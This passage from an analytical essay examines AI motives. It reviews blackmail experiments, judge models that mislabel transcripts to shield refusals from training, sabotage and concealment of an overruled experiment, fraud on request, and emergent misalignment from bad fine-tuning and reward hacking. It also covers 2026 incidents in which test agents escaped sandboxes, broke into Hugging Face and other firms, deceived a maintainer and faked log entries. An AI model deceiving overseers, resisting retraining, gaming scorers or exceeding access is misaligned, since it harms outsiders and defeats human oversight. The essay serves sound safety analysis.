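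Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Fortune calls 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gives a range of 65% to 96% for the leading models in runs where the model faced both a threat of termination and a conflict between its goal and the company's.

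This is instrumental harm. The affair was useful to the model only as a threat, whereas a malicious agent might have exposed it just to see the man suffer. The case also looks very much like the off-switch example.

The experiment can be criticized as artificial, because the researchers gave the model a secret and a reason to use it, which real offices seldom do so neatly. Anthropic itself called a harsher version "extremely contrived". In that version, models could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. A contrived test can still be informative. Car makers drive cars into concrete walls to learn what happens in a crash, though this doesn't tell them how often people crash. Similarly, the 96% blackmail rate shows that the models were capable of choosing blackmail, but it is very little evidence of how often they would do it at work.

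It is also unclear whether the models had worked out that staying switched on would serve their goals. A model that has read thousands of thrillers might recognise the plot and continue it. Anthropic's later *Teaching Claude why* gives this explanation some support. The behaviour might have come from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or later training might have accidentally rewarded it. Anthropic now thinks pre-training is largely responsible. Nearly all its later safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, which did little to prepare a model for acting on its own with tools.

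Anthropic then tried several ways to stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. Training a model on examples of resisting temptation in situations very like the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the same examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In another experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

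The stories are the most revealing part because they don't change what a model stands to gain from blackmail. If that gain alone had driven its behaviour, they should have made no difference. In the off-switch example, they would be like raising *k*, the points the agent loses for tampering with the switch. The stories' effect supports Omohundro's qualification that his drives will be present unless something counteracts them, and it suggests that fairly modest training can do a lot to counteract them, at least in current models.

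Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, never resorting to blackmail. But a model might behave well because it recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Interfering with a model's internal activity can disrupt other things too, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model believing the situation was real. Still, we would expect such an increase if some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Anthropic concedes that its methods can't yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

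### Lying to protect a principle

The best test of motive comes from the same 2026 report. AI companies increasingly use models as judges of other models' behaviour, and the judges' grades can determine what later models learn. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. In some, it had declined to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

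The researchers then varied what they told the judge about how its labels would be used. In one version, transcripts marked "non-compliant" would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help to train the refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when transcripts marked "compliant" would be used this way instead, and was 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the first version and 3.3% in the reversed one. The transcripts were the same throughout, so confusion about what had happened in them can't explain the difference.

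Part of the problem was a loophole in the instructions: a judge could count refusing a bad order as a kind of compliance with a higher one. A stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it openly refused to choose one, which is much better than lying. When the researchers kept the looser definition and added an official option to decline, several Claude models still sometimes gave the false label, including Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of calls.

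Models from other companies did this far less. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of the transcripts under the first version of the prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1%. But the researchers chose the transcripts because they covered subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and they did not search as hard for subjects that might lead the other models to mislabel.

Like the blackmail, the false labels are a means to an end, but many people would admire this end. Bostrom predicted that agents would try to preserve their present goals, and Opus 4.8 did treat the labels as a threat to future versions of itself in some of its reasoning. Other judges objected to training any AI to obey harmful requests. In either case, a model can deceive the people in charge of it because of its scruples, which suggests that good values may not be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

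In another of the report's scenarios, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment that it believes will remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent to further training, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one run, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

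In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which are too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference. Lynch and colleagues were looking for scenarios in which models would fail, and adjusted the details until some did. Their results show that such failures recur, but can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often real assistants sabotage their employers.

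### Fraud on request

Sometimes the user has the bad motive. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Marcus, the founder of a failing startup, has paid himself $35,000 and doesn't want his investors to find out. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a misleading notice, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from the company's records when Marcus asked it to tidy the file. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the directors had approved the payment.

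In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time and GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In other runs GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and refused to continue, and in some it warned the investors without Marcus's knowledge. The researchers conclude that models that helped with such requests had generally failed to notice the harm.

That would make it an error, but indifference could look the same from outside. The blackmailer has to reason about what its victim fears, whereas an indifferent agent can leave the victim out of its reasoning. Indifference is therefore harder to demonstrate in an experiment than blackmail, even though it is the motive in the most famous statement of the danger.

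### Training that produces villains

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues came across something closer to malice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of the answers praised the enslavement of humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

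They also ran two comparisons, recounted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning on secure code did not turn the models bad, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the request presented it as educational. A teacher who asks for a flawed program to show a class gets what he wants, while a customer who asks for a working program and gets a flawed one has been cheated. Since the flaws alone didn't turn the models bad, the change apparently depended on what supplying them implied about the assistant.

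*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), extended the finding beyond code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Slightly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers without showing it any examples to copy. Some of the models trained this way wrote in their reasoning that they had a "bad boy persona".

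To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate patterns called features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand or so that had become most active after the bad training, then turned each one up or down and watched what the model did. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally becomes active when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include German airmen laughing about machine-gunning a crowd and a fan fiction character who schemes to trap Harry Potter into marriage. Turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.

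On this account, the model had learned during pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning it to give bad advice strengthened the nasty characters because they are the sort of people who give bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. Losing good habits also seems to matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies other features that the bad training weakens, and restoring some of these also improves the model's behaviour.

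Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They trained six models on bad data and tested them on 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the training, they measured how similar the original model's internal representation of each question was to its representations of the training examples. The trained models tended to give less harmful answers to less similar questions. The average correlation between dissimilarity and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Models that were only told to act evil did not reliably show this pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that the effects of bad training spread from its examples to similar questions, as those of other training do, and that it doesn't switch the whole model to an evil character.

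They also failed to find a single internal direction for evil that all such models share. Removing a medical-advice model's own "misalignment direction" cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%.

These results are strong evidence against a wholesale change of personality, but weaker evidence against personas altogether. The comparison models told to be evil varied widely, with correlations from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another, so they don't show well how a "general" evil character behaves. People also act more in character in some settings than in others. Training could partly strengthen a villainous persona that appears mainly in conversations resembling the training data, which would fit both Li's measurements and OpenAI's success in turning the behaviour up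 and down. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival account, by Wyse and colleagues, in which the training makes a model more likely to follow instructions and to interpret them as hostile in intent, with no persona involved.

Emergent misalignment may also occur when no one has deliberately fed a model bad data. One possible cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task, and which can arise without anyone wanting it. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Li and colleagues cite as showing that reinforcement learning with reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat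 on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active. Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model malicious, but in both studies it worsened the model's behavior beyond the task it had cheated on.

### Is a learned villain malicious?

These models often express malice in what they write, but it is much less clear that they want harm for its own sake. An actor playing Iago can say hateful things with conviction without wanting to harm his fellow actors.

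Some of the villainous answers are close to parody. Several of the ten features OpenAI found involve sarcasm or satire, and turning up the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues took care not to count obviously satirical answers as misaligned, but "rob a bank" is still something a person might say as a joke.

The malicious behavior is also easy to remove. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A person who wanted to hurt others would not usually lose that desire after brief training in secure programming. However, the model had no opportunity to resist the retraining, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable agent in the same role would try to avoid it.

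The actor comparison stops being reassuring once the model can do real damage. If a model with control of a company's systems consistently looked for ways to hurt people across many situations because its character would do so, it would meet any practical test for malice, even if it was playing a part. Current experiments fall well short of showing such behavior. Most of them record answers to questions, and Li's results suggest that the hostility weakens as the questions become less like the training examples.

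These experiments weaken Michael Shermer's argument that no programmer would bother to make an AI vengeful. Betley and colleagues only trained models to write bad code, and the hostility came from something the models had already learned. A model can therefore acquire something very like malice without anyone intending it.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

An AI could also do harm by accident. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether highly capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results scatter around their own average. Error equals bias squared plus variance, and they use "incoherence" to mean the share of error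 that comes from variance.

Suppose three programs each recommend a dose of medicine four times for the same patient, and the right dose is 10 milligrams.

| Program | Four recommendations | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| C | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Program A behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong dose, while program C's doses are right on average, with some too high and some too low. C is the most incoherent of the three but also the most accurate, so a rise in incoherence doesn't mean a model is getting worse.

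Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

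Size had a less consistent effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

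This is evidence against one part of the classic doom story. Taking over the world would presumably require a very long series of actions, and the models became more erratic as the series got longer. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like a machine steadily carrying out a plan of its own. However, averaging several attempts at a question made the models less erratic, with the variance falling in proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again, but it could check a plan several times before taking the first step.

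This measure is also problematic for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model blackmails someone in a fraction *p* of its runs. The bias squared is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*. At Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96%, the incoherence is 4%. At Sonnet 4.5's rate of 7%, it is 93%, even if each blackmail letter was part of a careful plan. The measure shows how predictable an outcome is across attempts, so a dangerous plan that a model adopts only occasionally would count as a hot mess. This arithmetic can't account for the main findings, since the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on easy questions and were also more consistent when they erred.

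The study's most important limitation is that its tasks had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training goals suited those tasks well. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers had rewarded the wrong thing, which is the situation that concerns people who warn about superintelligence. The study therefore gives good reason to expect many accidents, but it can't show that a badly chosen goal would be harmless.

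### Human drives or alien drives?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the recorded misbehaviour fits their theory that training gives AIs strange goals that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that AIs made with anything like current methods would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing alien aims. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the AI company Mechanize, think the misbehaviour fits the opposite theory. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is a reply to the book.

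Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence for "alien drives" in an online appendix: the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, the test in which models could let an executive die, cheating on coding tasks, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT's period of extreme flattery, and cases in which chatbots drove users to delusion or suicide. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare and that most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemites.

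Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about where the behaviour comes from. Anthropic traced the blackmail largely to pre-training on text, most of which people wrote, and Vetter and colleagues traced the features that control emergent misalignment to stories about villains. Even the Claude judges that gave false labels behaved in a recognisably human way, like an official who falsifies a form because he thinks the policy is wicked.

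But a human motive isn't necessarily safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that if people would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, they should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. This argument depends a great deal on which humans the AIs resemble. Few people would want to give unlimited power to someone who resorts to blackmail when he is about to lose his job, even if his motives were easy to understand.

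Some of the evidence also looks less human. Li and colleagues took models with emergent misalignment and added one or a few random fragments of text to the end of a question, leaving its meaning almost unchanged. Depending on the fragments, the harmfulness of the answers varied by an average of between 52 and 74 points on a 100-point scale. A human bigot wouldn't become decent because of such a small change to a question. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the strange behaviour that models show when people deliberately try to trick them, because a superintelligence wouldn't be operating among such tricks. But that argument doesn't cover random fragments, which aren't tricks. Still, hostility that comes and goes with meaningless text looks more like incoherence than a steady alien goal.

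A deeper disagreement is over what good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason. They complain that a theory can't be tested if both good and bad behaviour count as signs of alien goals.

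The complaint about testing is fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if they said in advance which results would change their minds. The point about the cookies is weaker, because people trust a colleague partly from knowing a great deal about human beings in general, and nobody trained him repeatedly to seem generous. There was also a specific reason for some doubt about Sonnet 4.5, since its blackmail rate rose when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. A rise to 7% falls far short of showing a secret plan to kill everyone, but it shows that good behaviour in a test is less informative than it looks.

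The two sides also disagree about whether developers get what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured whatever helped people reproduce but ended up with people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds little of what a brain contains, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

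Emergent misalignment is a difficult case for both comparisons. OpenAI trained a model to give bad advice about cars, and it also recommended robbing banks, which no one would have expected from the training data alone. But Li and colleagues could predict fairly well, before training began, which questions would bring out the worst answers. Developers don't always get what they train for, but the surprises seem to follow patterns that researchers can learn. How reassuring this is depends on whether patterns learned in weaker systems still hold in much stronger ones, which no experiment on current models can settle.

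## What incidents with real systems show about motive

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested for their hacking ability broke into the computers of several organisations that had no part in the tests. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. To measure the agents' ability, the developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards. But nobody had written a plot to tempt the agents, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiments, and the organisations they broke into were real.

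### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI gave each agent a closed-off computer environment without direct internet access and meant to isolate it from the other agents. Some agents had enough budget to work for days.

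The agents found ways to reach the internet and message each other. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service and OpenAI's own research systems.

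OpenAI let two employees of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research read roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

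The agents attacked Hugging Face for a petty reason: they wanted to fool an automated scorer. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Within hours, agents stuck on such tasks had worked out how to produce the flags anyway. But the research paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

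The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI didn't run the check they expected, and METR concludes that an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had. So the agents did real and unnecessary harm to a company as a means to a test score.

METR looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, using other AI agents to label the reasons each one gave. An agent could give more than one. Ninety-seven cited the scorer (its code, information about it or access to it), and 89 cited solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six cited getting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 cited helping the other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30%.

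OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR's account seems more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution. The difference matters little for the question of malice, because both accounts describe instrumental harm and none of the seven motives METR lists is a wish to hurt Hugging Face.

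### What the agents knew

Some early reports made the agents sound more innocent than they were. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's remark has proved more accurate than Fortune's suggestion.

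In the records that METR examined, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that it was going out of bounds, then justified carrying on by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it too.

A few agents had scruples that changed what they did. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed to the others that it email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the plan when one of them vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. Objecting to manipulation during a break-in is odd, but it shows that these agents weren't completely indifferent to outsiders.

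But these scruples rarely made much difference. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. METR searched all the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to. Most of these agents' objections seem to have been too weak to outweigh a chance of passing the test, like a small penalty in the off-switch example.

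The agents also made sacrifices for each other, which we wouldn't expect if each were simply seeking a high score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. One got permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and decided to go ahead. Several of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, which explains why they were willing to take the risk but not why they cared whether the others passed.

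OpenAI thinks this came from training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to places without one. If so, a willingness to cooperate, which people usually admire, made the attack much bigger.

### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found earlier cases of reward hacking. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it exactly, and the training process rewarded the copy as a correct answer. In another, the instructions said that a social media post must show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time. During one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside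 their task more and more often.

This is a more ordinary origin for a harmful motive than anything in the classic stories. The developers rewarded results, sometimes without noticing how the agent had got them, and the agent learned to get results by whatever means worked. Nobody had picked its goal at random or accidentally left a villain's speeches in the training data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That seems right, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and the agents were trying to pass the test.

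After the attack, OpenAI tested how often its models would compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that come with its products. If the models had a firm wish to harm people, those changes probably wouldn't have lowered the rate so much, although an agent hiding such a wish would also behave better when it expected closer supervision. These were the company's own preliminary experiments, so the result needs independent confirmation.

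### Break-ins by agents that thought they were playing a game

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In every case the model's task was to find a flag hidden on another machine. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

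Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and it attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company the model had never heard of, and it used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

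Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. OpenAI judged its own case more harshly, calling the Hugging Face attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop. The difference between these judgments is partly fair. A guard who shoots at an intruder during a drill because he was told that everyone is carrying blanks has made a terrible mistake, but he isn't a murderer. Most of what the Claude models did was incompetent error of this kind, and the people who set up the test made the first error.

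The excuse is weakest for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic says models that did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But in its more detailed account, Anthropic attributes that reasoning to Opus 4.7 in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model seems to have known it was attacking a real company but not to have cared enough to stop, which looks more like indifference.

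Mythos 5's motive is harder to judge. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. The mistake may have been sincere, but it also removed the model's own objection to publishing. The model went to a great deal of trouble to open the accounts it needed, and Anthropic concedes that this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

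Anthropic notes that its newest model was the only one to stop after identifying the target as real, and says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It rightly adds that three isolated cases can't establish a trend.

### Fake people and a real maintainer

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, had turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

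In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied doing anything wrong, then submitted a new version while claiming to have fixed an accident. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

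AISI believes the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't succeed within the rules, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Impossible tasks make this behaviour more likely, but they can't fully explain it.

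The deception was more personal than anything at Hugging Face, where METR found that agents mostly aimed to fool the automated scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving humans. To pressure a maintainer, an agent has to consider what would persuade him, as a blackmailer does. This is a clear case of instrumental harm, because the agent treats the person as a means to its goal.

That is true only if the agent knew that the maintainer was a person. At one point it reasoned that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but according to iTnews it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. AISI calls the evidence mixed. Perhaps the agent thought it was in a game like poker, where bluffing isn't swindling because the players have agreed to play, but the maintainer had not agreed to anything.

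In both the Anthropic test and the AISI test, Mythos 5 considered whether its surroundings were real and settled on an answer that let it continue. In a person, we would call this wishful thinking. In other runs, the model may have reached the opposite answer and stopped, which would have left no incident to report. Still, a system that tends to believe whatever lets it finish its task can do a lot of damage without malice.

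### Hostile words and little power

The best-known examples of AI systems that sounded malicious are older and did much less. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot to answer questions in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose during a long conversation that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. Sydney could search the web and write text, but it could not carry out a threat. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that it tended to pick up the user's tone. The company limited the length of conversations in response.

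In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in reply to users. xAI apologised, blamed newly added instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, and removed those instructions. Grok's posts could do harm because they could reach a very large audience, but Grok could do almost nothing except post.

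If these systems had a motive, their makers' explanations suggest it was something close to mimicry. Sydney grew hostile when people provoked it, and Grok did so on a website where it had many antisemites to imitate. A lasting hatred wouldn't depend so much on the people around the system. The companies had an interest in blaming a temporary fault, but their explanations fit the experiments in which models adopt a villain's persona from text.

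Sydney and Grok frightened or disgusted people because of their tone, while the 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote to each other about flags, budgets and helping their peers. A search for hateful language would have caught the two chatbots and missed the agents. A system with both a hostile persona and an agent's tools is possible, but none appeared in these cases.

### Reading motives from logs

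All these judgements about motive depend heavily on what the models wrote while they worked. This written reasoning is useful evidence, particularly when it is incriminating, but it may leave out what caused the behaviour. People, too, can be sincere but wrong about why they did something.

The records of the Hugging Face attack were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the AI reader did not point out the deception. METR did not have time to carefully check the labels for the 100 agents' motives. At least 7% of the records also contained entries that the attackers had faked, although all the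 fakes METR found were obvious, small-scale tests.

The agents' behaviour gives some independent support. One agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which a vandal would have had no reason to do. Experiments on motive test for this kind of change, but here it happened only once and nobody controlled the conditions. The agent's record also ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget rather than lost interest.

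OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, and says it stands by its conclusions. But it admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The series of incidents is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and GitHub confirmed to AISI that the agents had broken its rules.

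A more serious problem is that the public knows only about incidents that somebody detected and chose to disclose. All the 2026 cases described here also come from hacking tests, in which the developers had told the agents to attack something, so they are a poor guide to how often AI agents do harm in ordinary work. Even among the tests, the rates differ greatly. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found forbidden actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions, and neither figure can serve as a general rate of misbehaviour.

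None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. The agents at Hugging Face did gather credentials and computing power, as instrumental convergence would predict, but they did so to pass a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should also ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation did not include that question.

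One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. The description is fair with regard to motive, because hundreds of agents knowingly attacked a company they had no grudge against. Their reason was slight, and they wouldn't have had it if they had understood the marking scheme correctly. Whether there will be another warning depends on how quickly such agents become more capable, which we can't infer from their motives.

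## Arguments about capability: what can intelligence alone achieve?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to hack into a company, but nobody thinks they could have taken over the world. Doom arguments concern a system with far greater powers, and critics object that proponents give it those powers by definition.

Defining an AI as able to do anything tells us nothing about real AIs, just as imagining a burglar who can open any safe tells us nothing about real burglars or safes. A conditional argument is more useful because people can dispute it. If someone claims that a burglar with a particular drill could open a particular safe in twenty minutes, people can test the drill or ask how he would get twenty minutes alone with the safe. The claim that an AI could take over a great many computers if it found software flaws faster than people could repair them is also a conditional argument.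 Critics can check whether an AI could find flaws that fast, and whether this would let it take over the computers.

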